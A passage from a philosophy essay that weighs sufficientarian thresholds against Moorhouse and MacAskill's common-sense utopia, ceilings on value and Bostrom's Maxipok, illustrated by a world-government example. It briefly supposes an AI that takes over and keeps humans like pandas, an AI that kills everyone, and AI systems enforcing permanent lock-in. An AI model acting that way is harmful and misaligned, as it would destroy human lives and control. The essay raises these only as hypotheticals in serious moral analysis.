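Evidence about what people think can correct philosophers who assume that everyone shares their intuitions. If a sufficientarian claims that ordinary people stop caring about further gains once everyone has enough, the student groups and the Hamburg ratings count against the claim. But a popular view can be mistaken, and judgments about rent and wages may not apply to the distant future.

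One difficulty is that the gains were small. The highest income in the students' practice problem was $32,000, and the most generous housing was only twice what a household needed. Someone who saw little point in going from 1,000 units of housing to 2,000 might still see great value in curing every disease. Also, a person who cares less about extra money for people who are already comfortable may care just as much about their welfare.

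The student groups also chose for five people who already existed. Requiring that nobody fall below a floor is sensible in a group that small, but in a population of 100 billion someone will always fall short, so the same rule would exclude every available future. The experiment would be hard to repeat with futures that contain different people. To be impartial between those futures, a participant would have to imagine not knowing whether she would exist at all, and it is unclear which choice would then be in her self-interest.

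A more relevant survey would present two futures in which the same people all have enough, and which differ only in how far above the threshold those people are. Respondents could then say how much deprivation they would accept to move from the modest future to the flourishing one. Their answers would show whether they discount gains above the threshold, and by how much, provided they could imagine a life at 1,000 well enough to compare it with a life at 110.

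## Common-sense utopia: would an abundant and free future be good enough?

A number such as 110 gives little idea of what a life would be like. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a good future in words instead. At any time, a hundred billion people are alive and wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or elsewhere, as they prefer. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and digital beings suffer very little.

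Moorhouse and MacAskill call this common-sense utopia. It would pass nearly every test of sufficiency that philosophers have proposed. The description doesn't mention voting, so Axelsen and Nielsen might ask whether Ruth has a vote, but it doesn't rule out giving her one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that easygoing liberalism, their name for the view that abundance and freedom are basically all a mostly great future needs, is probably wrong.

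They don't discuss sufficientarianism by name, and neither do the commenters below. Their argument still matters to sufficientarians, many of whom would be satisfied with such a world.

### Measuring a future by a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Another future has a value of p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a probability p of a best feasible future, and extinction otherwise. For example, if common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 30 percent chance of extinction, its value is 0.7.

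A future is near-best if it has a value of at least 0.9, and mostly great if it has a value of at least 0.5. These aren't thresholds in the sufficientarian sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special significance to 0.5, and on their scale, going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

They call a moral view easygoing if many of the futures we might get come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if few do. Roughly, a view is fussy if a mostly great future has less than a 1 percent chance, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

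Common sense seems easygoing about what counts as a good enough future. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of a truly best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but they end up thinking these intuitions are mistaken.

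Turning down that gamble shows only that someone values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. Someone who thinks it mostly great must also turn down any gamble with less than a 50 percent chance of the best future, and someone who thinks it near-best must turn down one with an 89 percent chance.

She might also turn down a gamble she thinks is better. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes hoping for an outcome from choosing it. A person may hope for the gamble because it has more value, and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. So it is more useful to ask what she would hope for if nobody had to choose.

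Even then, the people now alive complicate the answer. A commenter pointed out that extinction after a billion pleasant years would be much better than a violent extinction soon, and MacAskill agreed that the definition should have specified near-term extinction. That kind of extinction would probably kill everyone we know. Lukas Gloor raised a related point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025) in March 2025. He found common-sense utopia appealing because existing people and their loved ones would carry on, and he didn't want other considerations to swamp their interests. A sufficientarian can say something similar, since people who die early in a catastrophe don't get enough. She might reject the gamble without thinking that gains above the threshold are small.

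### What a happy world could still miss

The simplest way for common-sense utopia to fall short is by being small. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, and a society around a single star would achieve far less.

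Size wouldn't be enough, either, because the best uses of resources may be much better than ordinary good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But an experience can be twice as intense without being twice as valuable, so the survey is weak evidence about how good the best lives could be.

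People might live with other failures without noticing them. A society might choose a small, very happy population when a huge and slightly less happy one would be better, or the reverse. It might fill the universe with blissful beings who know nothing and have no friends, ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, or make everyone's life the same. It might mistreat digital beings, or engineer people to be content with too little. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take sides on most of these questions, but they argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would approve of.

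To show how one mistake could ruin most of the future's value, they treat that value as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. This is a little like Axelsen and Nielsen's theory, in which a surplus in one area of life can't make up for a lack in another. But in their theory it is enough to reach a threshold in each area, while the product keeps rising as the factors improve. If five factors all score 0.8, the product is only 0.33. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since no score can be negative.

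Carl Shulman made a different objection in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. If the value of the future depends on getting a great many factors right, we'll still get plenty of them wrong whatever we improve. We might raise that value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, a much smaller gain than we could make in a world where people tend to get things right. MacAskill replied that this is true if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five. They were discussing where to direct our efforts, and did not settle whether the future is fragile in this way.

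Moorhouse and MacAskill also appeal to history. Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived among grave wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women, often without recognizing them as wrongs. This is good reason to think our descendants will overlook something too. But slaves lacked enough by almost any standard, so the examples mostly show that people fail to notice deprivation, and are weaker evidence that people would fail to notice missed opportunities in a world where everyone has enough.

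Another of their arguments concerns how we imagine utopia. People often think that one more achievement would make their lives nearly perfect, then want something else once they have it. In the same way, we might get used to common-sense utopia and start to see vast room for improvement. We might be right, but if our expectations would rise in any case, we couldn't judge from our dissatisfaction how much value was left to gain.

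### How small would further gains have to be?

We can add a threshold to Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale to see what a sufficientarian would have to assume in order to disagree with them. The model is an illustration made up here for that purpose, and neither they nor their critics use it. Keep extinction at 0, let a future in which everyone just reaches the threshold be worth 1, and let e be the value of all the further gains that are possible. The best feasible future is then worth 1 + e, so the barely sufficient one has this share of the best value:

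1 / (1 + e)

| Value of all further gains (e) | Share of the best value in a barely sufficient future |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

A barely sufficient future is near-best only if e is at most one ninth. That is, everything above the threshold, including any extra people, must be worth no more than a ninth of what we gain by avoiding extinction and bringing everyone up to the threshold. Such a future is mostly great only if e is at most 1.

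The three sets of weights from the tax case give very different values of e. Suppose that the population is fixed, that the best possible life is at 1,000, and that extinction is as bad as everyone being at 0. Lifting someone from 0 to the threshold of 100 is worth 150 under all three. Raising that person from 100 to 1,000 is worth nothing under the cut-off, 45 under the drop and 495 under the bend. So e is 0 under the cut-off, 0.3 under the drop and 3.3 under the bend, and a barely sufficient future has 100, 77 and 23 percent of the best possible future's value, respectively. Even the drop, which cuts a benefit's weight by 95 percent at the threshold, doesn't make such a future near-best.

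Common-sense utopia would be well above the threshold, which helps the sufficientarian. If a future achieves a fraction f of the possible gains above the threshold, its share of the best value is (1 + fe) / (1 + e). Under the bend, a future would be mostly great if it achieved about 35 percent of those gains, and one that achieves half of them is mostly great however large e is. So someone could accept that gains above the threshold matter enormously and still be easygoing, if she thought common-sense utopia had already secured most of them. But her case would then rest on how good life in that utopia is, and the threshold would add little to it.

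All these figures assume a fixed population, and without that assumption the sufficientarian's view is much harder to defend. Suppose that each of 10^22 stars could support its own common-sense utopia, and that each new one added as much value as the first. Then a single utopia would have only one part in 10^22 of the value of all of them. Discounting gains above the threshold doesn't change this, because it lowers the value of every utopia by the same proportion. A sufficientarian who wants common-sense utopia to be near-best must therefore hold both that further gains to each person add little value once people have enough, and that more people add little value once there are a hundred billion.

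She could go further and adopt the view, which Kyllönen sets out and Huseby has defended, that adding people who have enough never makes a population better. But then common-sense utopia would be no better than an empty world, and we couldn't set up the scale from 0 to 1.

Sufficientarians who give absolute priority to people below the threshold can't use this scale either. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these is continuity, which requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Suppose everyone is at 1,000 in the best future, everyone is at 110 in the middle one, and everyone is at 1,000 in the worst except one person at 99, below the threshold. If any risk of someone falling short outweighs any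 gain above the threshold, then the middle future for certain is better than every gamble that might leave that person at 99. No gamble is exactly as good as the middle future, so the view violates continuity.

Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that some reasonable views reject these axioms, so they haven't refuted the lexical sufficientarian.

### A ceiling on value

A sufficientarian who holds that more people add little needs some limit on the value of a larger future. MacAskill suggested at Tremlett's symposium that such a limit might be common sense. He described an earlier version of the utopia, which stayed within the solar system and ended in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase. If value is proportional to the size of a civilization, this society has less than one part in 10^22 of all possible value. A one in 10^22 chance of ideal societies around every star, with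 near-term extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guarantee of this utopia. MacAskill thought this "seems wild" and called it the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

The problem also arises when the probabilities aren't tiny. MacAskill found it problematic to give up the utopia for a 10 percent chance of one 20 times as large and a 90 percent chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value. But he thought views on which extra value counts for less and less have serious problems too, and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

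Tyler John, another participant, replied that a limit of 10^12 people would be a strange thing to find "written in the stars". David Manheim suggested that if identical lives add less value than varied ones, a limited number of people might realize most of the possible value. This reason for a limit is less arbitrary and more promising, but it makes the limit depend on how many different kinds of good life there are, and nobody knows whether a hundred billion people could exhaust them.

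Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most kinds of limit don't make a view easygoing. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes almost no practical difference. The universe probably contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, so humanity can add only a tiny fraction of the total, and over so small a range the value curve is nearly straight. Doubling the good things humanity creates would therefore still almost double the value they add. It would also be odd for a sufficientarian to rely on such a ceiling, because whether our future was near-best would depend on the number of aliens.

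A low ceiling on the difference humanity makes would have more effect. But someone who accepts it may have to prefer one option even when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. She also still has to decide how to combine good things with bad ones.

As an example, suppose that x units of good things are worth x / (1 + x), which approaches 1 without reaching it, and that x units of bad things are bad to the same degree. On joint counting, we subtract the units of bad things from the units of good things and then apply the formula. On separate counting, we apply the formula to each and then subtract the result for bad things from the result for good things.

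| | Joint counting | Separate counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Joint counting favours the larger, flawed future, while separate counting favours the smaller, perfect one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural, but it makes the value of a large future extremely sensitive to anything bad in it.

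If one part in 10^22 of a civilization around all 10^22 stars is bad, the bad parts add up to one star system. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling, then by symmetry one star system of bad things gets at least halfway to the floor. The good things can't be worth more than 1 and the bad things subtract at least a half, so the whole civilization is worth at most a half and isn't mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to today's world, with wealth of 400 trillion dollars, spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. The amount should be less than a ten-millionth of a dollar, which is still tiny.

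This result doesn't count against common-sense utopia, because the argument starts by assuming that common-sense utopia is at least mostly great. It concludes that a vastly larger future with a minute share of bad things isn't mostly great. On this argument, good futures are a narrow target only because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect humanity to settle other stars. Someone who counts goods and bads separately, with a low ceiling on the value of the goods, has a reason to want humanity to stay small, since the same rate of suffering adds up to much less in one solar system than in 10^22 of them.

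If goods and bads count jointly, people who put a low ceiling on value can think a mostly great future is easy to reach. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, has a total value of zero and is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small addition could make so much difference. Sufficientarians have a stronger reason to object, because a future with a million galaxies of deprived beings shouldn't count as nearly ideal, whatever else it contains. They will probably want to count deprivation separately, but then they have to accept the one in 10^22 result.

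A commenter, OscarD, proposed a way to count jointly without this tipping. In a good future, we multiply average welfare by a function of the number of people that levels off as the number grows. Adding one more happy solar system to countless others then changes the value very little. MacAskill replied that Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest view of this kind, and agreed that it avoids the tipping. But he thought it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look good on balance. If the value of good futures is limited but the badness of bad ones is not, even a small chance of enormous suffering can outweigh a very likely utopia. Sufficientarians who limit the value of good lives but not the badness of deprivation face the same problem, and may again end up preferring the empty world.

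### Averaging over moral views

Most people aren't certain whether value has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views: one with no limits, one with both a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
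| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533, which makes it mostly great but far from the best. These figures are invented, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the method is bad because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, someone who learned that would have had to give the view with no limits less than a billionth of its former weight in choices between smaller outcomes.

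Small changes to the stakes move common-sense utopia below the line. If the distance from extinction to the best future matters twice as much on the view with no limits as on the other two, the average falls to 0.4, and if it matters ten times as much, the average falls to 0.13. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the fairest ways of comparing the views give more weight to the one with no limits. But a note in MacAskill's series mentions a possible reply. If we didn't know what the universe was like, people who hold the view with no limits would want most of their influence in universes where they could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, so maybe they should have very little influence here.

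The method also affects what to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a risky one:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Risky | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If we count the near-best future as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future, simple averaging gives the safe option a value of about 0.53 and the risky one about −333. Nearly all of that difference comes from the value of −10,000 on a single view. If we adjust the views so that outcomes are equally spread out on each, the two options are almost equal, with the safe one slightly ahead. If we instead compare the views in pairs, according to what they seem to agree on, the risky option is much better.

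A sufficientarian who cared only about the chance that everyone has enough would have a simpler argument for the safe option. It offers a 95 percent chance of a future at least as good as common-sense utopia, compared with 70 percent for the alternative. The drawback is that she would choose the safe option just as readily if the near-best future were a million times better than common-sense utopia.

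### Far below the best, and still acceptable

MacAskill writes that the future could be "truly wonderful" compared with the present and yet fall radically short of what is possible. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session with readers, Moorhouse worries that measuring futures as fractions of the best creates a "missing mood". A future with a tiny fraction of the best value might sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved so far.

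A sufficientarian who calls common-sense utopia good enough may not disagree with Moorhouse and MacAskill. If she means that it would be acceptable, because nobody in it has a complaint and the people who brought it about did nothing wrong, she can also believe that its value is 0.0001. Moorhouse and MacAskill are measuring how good outcomes are, and MacAskill says he doesn't think people must always maximize the good. She disagrees with them only if she means that further gains hardly matter, because then she needs e to be small.

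Moorhouse comes closest to a sufficiency test when he describes someone who cares little about scale. This person thinks the future is great if her own corner of it is how she wants it and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. He says that the series gives reasons to doubt such views but that they are "not totally doomed", though he doesn't say how they could be defended. A sufficientarian might argue that the rest of the universe only has to be good enough, not ideal.

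Whether e is small affects what to work on. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century and that the future will be a tenth as good as it could be if humanity survives. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 percent of the best possible future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the future ideal if humanity survives would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much.

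We can redo this comparison with e. Suppose that if humanity survives, everyone will have just enough. Guaranteeing survival adds 0.2 × 1, and achieving all the further gains adds 0.8 × e, so improving the future is 4e times as important as guaranteeing survival. When e is 9, this gives MacAskill's figure of 36. When e is a quarter, the two are equally important. When e is one ninth, as it must be for a barely sufficient future to count as near-best, guaranteeing survival is more than twice as important. These figures compare only the size of the two problems. MacAskill thinks progress on improving the future may be harder, so he puts it in the same range of priority as survival, not clearly above it.

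A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, which reposts the summary on the forum LessWrong, doubted that any of these questions matter yet. The commenter thought we should make sure that the first very powerful AI does what its operators intend and that decent people are in charge of it. Those people could work out the best future later. That is reasonable as long as nobody makes irreversible decisions in the meantime. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people may, for instance by locking in their unreflective values or letting whoever arrives first claim other star systems.

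Another reader, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target. But since Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will hit it, the reader asked why we shouldn't aim instead for a future that is very good, fairly easy to reach and hard to lose. This could be the better plan even on their own scale. Suppose the future is heading for a value of 0.1. Reliably raising it to 0.3 is better than a plan that has a 10 percent chance of raising it to 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, which has an expected value of only 0.19. The reader can accept that gains above 0.3 matter, and need only think that we are unlikely to get them by aiming at them directly.

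## Aiming for an acceptable outcome: Bostrom's rule and the world government case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also recommends aiming for something short of the best. Under his rule, Maxipok, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe either brings intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently and drastically destroys its potential to develop well.

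In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom told utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Such utilitarians can't think that all OK outcomes are equally good, because they count every further gain at full value. They can use the threshold to guide their choices while still judging some outcomes above it to be better than others.

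In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) objected that Bostrom had shown how much humanity's potential matters, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to fulfil it. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026).

### OK futures and sufficient lives

Maxipok sets a threshold for whole futures, while sufficientarians set one for each person's life. A future can meet either threshold without meeting the other.

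| | Everyone has enough | Some people fall short |
|---|---|---|
| No existential catastrophe | A flourishing civilization with nobody in need | The same civilization with one person in a million in need |
| Existential catastrophe | An AI takes over and keeps a few humans in comfort | A permanent tyranny keeps its subjects poor |

The example of the comfortable humans comes from MacAskill and Assadi, who imagine an AI that conserves our species much as we conserve giant pandas. Each of those humans might have enough, though perhaps not if having enough requires political freedom. Extinction belongs in the same cell of the table because there would be nobody left to have less than enough.

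The two thresholds also differ in whether they require a comparison with something better. Frankfurt wanted people to judge whether they have enough without comparing themselves with anyone better off. But whether a future is OK in Bostrom's sense depends on how much better it could have been, because an OK outcome cannot involve a drastic loss of potential. If people settled permanently for common-sense utopia around one star, the outcome would be OK on a view with a low ceiling on value, but an existential catastrophe on a view with no ceiling, because they would have lost nearly all the value they could have had.

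### Trading quality for survival

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can respond by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at every later time.

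Let extinction be worth 0 and survival without the world government be worth 1, and leave other risks aside.

| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Anyone who follows Maxipok must choose the world government, although it lowers expected value by 0.04. MacAskill and Assadi divide this change in expected value into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the chance of survival, multiplied by what survival was worth before. The trajectory impact is the change in what survival is worth, multiplied by the new chance of survival.

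Existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

Trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the first of these. The second is larger because the world government reduces the future's value by 5 percent to remove a 1 percent risk. If terrorists had a 6 percent chance of killing everyone, the world government would be the better choice, with an expected value of 0.95 compared with 0.94 without it.

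Suppose that both surviving futures are good enough, and that this makes them equally valuable. Each then counts as 1, so the world government has an expected value of 1.00 and the alternative 0.99, which reverses the verdict. Someone who calls both futures good enough, but means only that they are acceptable, doesn't have to agree, because she can still count the lost 5 percent.

A less extreme view can also reverse the verdict. MacAskill and Assadi's 5 percent is a loss of value, so it already reflects any discount on gains above the threshold. Suppose instead that everyone loses 5 percent of their welfare, falling from 1,000 to 950. We can then reuse the three sets of weights from the tax case, again assuming that the population is fixed and that extinction is as bad as everyone being at 0.

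| Expected value per person | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 990 | 950 |
| Bend | 638.55 | 638.75 |
| Drop | 193.05 | 192.50 |
| Cut-off | 148.50 | 150 |

The world government comes out narrowly better on the bend and narrowly worse on the drop, even though the drop discounts gains above the threshold much more heavily overall. This is because the 50 units between 950 and 1,000 count for very little on the bend compared with the rest of a person's life, while on the drop they count as much as any other units above 100. So whether to trade quality for survival depends on the weight of the particular gains at stake, which we can't infer from how sharply the weight falls at the threshold.

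### Life under the world government

All this assumes that people under the world government would have enough, but a 5 percent loss can be distributed in different ways. In a population of 100 billion, everyone's welfare might fall from 1,000 to 950, or five billion people might fall from 1,000 to 0 while everyone else stayed at 1,000. Average welfare is 950 either way, and a follower of Maxipok could call both outcomes OK, but the second contains five billion deprived people.

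Authoritarian control might leave people without enough even if they were comfortable. By Axelsen and Nielsen's standard, a government that took away most people's influence would put them all below the threshold, much as Ruth's council does. This future then wouldn't be good enough, and the comparison of 1.00 with 0.99 wouldn't apply.

A sufficientarian with that standard might reject the world government for a reason of her own. If ten billion people are alive, the 1 percent risk of extinction without a world government means 100 million early deaths in expectation. But a world government would leave nearly everyone in every generation without political freedom. Being powerless is a much smaller shortfall than dying young, but over enough generations the total shortfall from powerlessness would be larger. She would still choose the world government if she gave deaths lexical priority over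 lost influence.

"Increased authoritarian control" might also mean something milder, such as more surveillance by a government that people can still vote out. In that case perhaps nobody would fall short.

At the other extreme, MacAskill and Assadi count a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, so nobody could defend it by appealing to Maxipok. Whether Maxipok supports a world government therefore depends on how large a loss counts as drastic. If the threshold is half the future's value, a follower of Maxipok must accept a government that destroys 49 percent of that value to remove a 1 percent risk, but refuse one that destroys 50 percent. Critics of Crisp objected to the same kind of sudden change for individual lives.

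### Do futures come in two kinds?

Maxipok would be easy to defend if nobody ever faced such a choice. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for a strong version of the claim that futures divide this way. It says that the value of the difference our civilization makes to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero (or low) or very high, and that nothing we do can produce a future outside those two clusters.

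Suppose that every future we could bring about in which we survive is worth between 0.99 and 1. Then no world government could make such a future 5 percent worse, and a person would lose almost nothing by thinking only about survival. She could accept that gains above the threshold matter as much as any others, but think that they will happen anyway or that nobody can affect them.

MacAskill and Assadi also make Maxipok more precise. On their version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must be almost as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action with 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact must have at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. Suppose there are only two projects. One removes a 1 percent risk of extinction, which adds 0.01. The other makes the future 3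 percent better if we survive, which adds almost 0.03. This version of Maxipok fails here because the second project is the best available but does nothing about existential risk. If Dichotomy is true, there are no projects like the second.

Bostrom's own reason for expecting two clusters is that many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best course, like objects captured by a planet's gravity once they come close enough. One argument for this relies on people having enough for themselves. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on herself, where ln is the natural logarithm, and one from each unit she spends on doing good. Once she has spent 100 on herself, spending more on herself adds less satisfaction than doing good, so she devotes the rest to doing good. That is 90 percent of her resources if she has 1,000 units, and 99.99 percent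 if she has a million.

That might describe some very rich people in the future, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt that it describes enough of them. Some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, don't level off. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People may also be wrong about what is good, and spend their surplus on building more and more temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

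### A narrow range for the upper bound

Dichotomy might also be true because value has a ceiling, and nearly every future in which we survive gets close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the ceiling would have to fall in a narrow range. If it is too high, many futures in which we survive will end up far below it. If it is too low, we are already close to it, and extinction would destroy little of the potential whose loss was supposed to make it so terrible.

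Suppose, for illustration, that the world has produced 1 unit of value so far and that surviving futures will produce between 100 and 10^22 units. Value adds up normally until it reaches the ceiling and then stops. For even the poorest surviving future to reach 90 percent of the ceiling, the ceiling can be no higher than about 111 units. For us to be no more than a tenth of the way there now, it must be at least 10. So the argument works only if the ceiling is between 10 and about 111 units, though it could be anywhere up to 10^22 or beyond.

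The range would be wider if surviving futures were more alike. But someone who defends Maxipok this way needs a reason to think that the ceiling lies inside that range, and the intuition that value has a limit somewhere is not such a reason.

Bad futures weaken this defence further. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which huge numbers of beings around our Sun live long lives of excruciating suffering. Making it ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, so there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be. Very bad futures would then vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. Making one of them less bad could be extremely important, even though it would not produce an OK outcome.

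### Dividing the stars

A third defence of Dichotomy allows value to have no ceiling. Perhaps the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call producing "valorium", is thousands of times better than nearly anything else people are likely to do. A future devoted to valorium would then be superb, and almost every other future would be comparatively worthless. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter have no value doesn't support this defence, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, as General Motors does with cars. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether valorium exists.

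Even if it does, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may care about producing it. If those groups hold 30 percent of the resources and nobody else produces anything of value, the future is worth 0.3 of the best. Raising their share to 31 percent adds about 0.01. Removing a 1 percent risk of extinction adds 0.003, because the future we save is worth only 0.3. In this example, the small change in who controls the resources matters more than three times as much as removing the extinction risk.

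One reader replied on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, that dividing space among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy. Differences between the groups would average out, so surviving futures would all have about the same value and nobody could do much to change it. This is right if the groups develop independently. But if they all start from the same laws or the same AI systems, an early change could affect most of them in the same direction and wouldn't average out.

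MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is about uncertainty. Suppose we give equal credence to a theory on which all surviving futures are worth about 1 and a theory on which their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Overall, a surviving future then has a 40 percent chance of being worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so a good deal of probability lies between the clusters.

A defender could answer that far more is at stake if the first theory is true, so we should act mainly on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some ways of comparing the stakes give this result for valorium, but that those methods also give a theory more weight the more extravagant its upside. They find that hard to accept, and think nobody should be confident in any particular method. Their argument from uncertainty is good against someone who is nearly certain of Dichotomy, but it doesn't show how often a person who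 followed Maxipok would choose badly.

### In defence of a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, a point that readers on the EA Forum emphasized. A single wrong answer doesn't refute a rule of thumb. A critic has to show that people would do better with another rule. The precise version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi reject is also stronger than Bostrom needed.

A weaker form of Dichotomy may also be enough to defend Maxipok. Perhaps most of the permanent mistakes we could make would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those mistakes would already count as existential catastrophes, so someone who followed Maxipok would try to prevent them, and the world government would be a rare exception. This defence is more plausible than strict Dichotomy, but it depends on how bad permanent mistakes tend to be, and nobody has good evidence about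 that.

Maxipok might also be easier to agree on. China, Russia and the United States could promise not to do anything that would end the world, even if they disagreed about which values should shape its future. For the 2025 symposium, Tremlett suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as reducing the risk of extinction. Ease of agreement is a reason to start with extinction, but a weaker reason to adopt Maxipok as a whole, because people will disagree about which futures without extinction are catastrophes. A critic of the world government, for example, might call it a catastrophe.

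A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the article, made the opposite complaint, that we don't know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might make us safer, but so might continuing and solving the safety problems before less careful developers build something dangerous. This is a difficulty for any rival rule too, and usually a worse one. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The world government decision easily qualifies, since it changes expected value by 0.04. But to apply this test, governments would have to estimate both the chance that humanity survives and how good its future would be.

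### Choices that nobody can reverse

Another possible defence of Maxipok doesn't depend on Dichotomy. It may be that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, while the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out first that this would support a narrower rule, to preserve the civilization that humans began. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would count as a continuation of that civilization, so the narrower rule would give no reason to prevent it.

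They also think a permanent lock-in of values, institutions or power is at least as likely this century as extinction. People could have AI systems enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, these systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever first settles a region of space might keep it forever. Even short-lived power could lead to lock-in. A dictator might use ten years in office to secure another twenty, and during those twenty acquire AI that makes the regime permanent.

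Reversibility makes a large difference to the world government case. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that later generations could dissolve the government and repair the damage, early enough for the temporary loss to be negligible. The expected loss then falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which gives the world government an expected value of 0.995. This is higher than the alternative's 0.99, so people should accept the world government. The two options are equal when the chance of reversal is 80 percent.

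The same is true of stopping at enough. If everyone is at 110 and people pause for a century to consider what to do next, they lose very little, because a century is only a ten-millionth of the history of a civilization that lasts a billion years. If they make the pause permanent, they lose all the gains between 110 and 1,000. How bad that is depends on the discount applied to gains above the threshold, so someone who is unsure about the discount has a good reason to avoid permanent decisions until she knows more.

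### Viatopia

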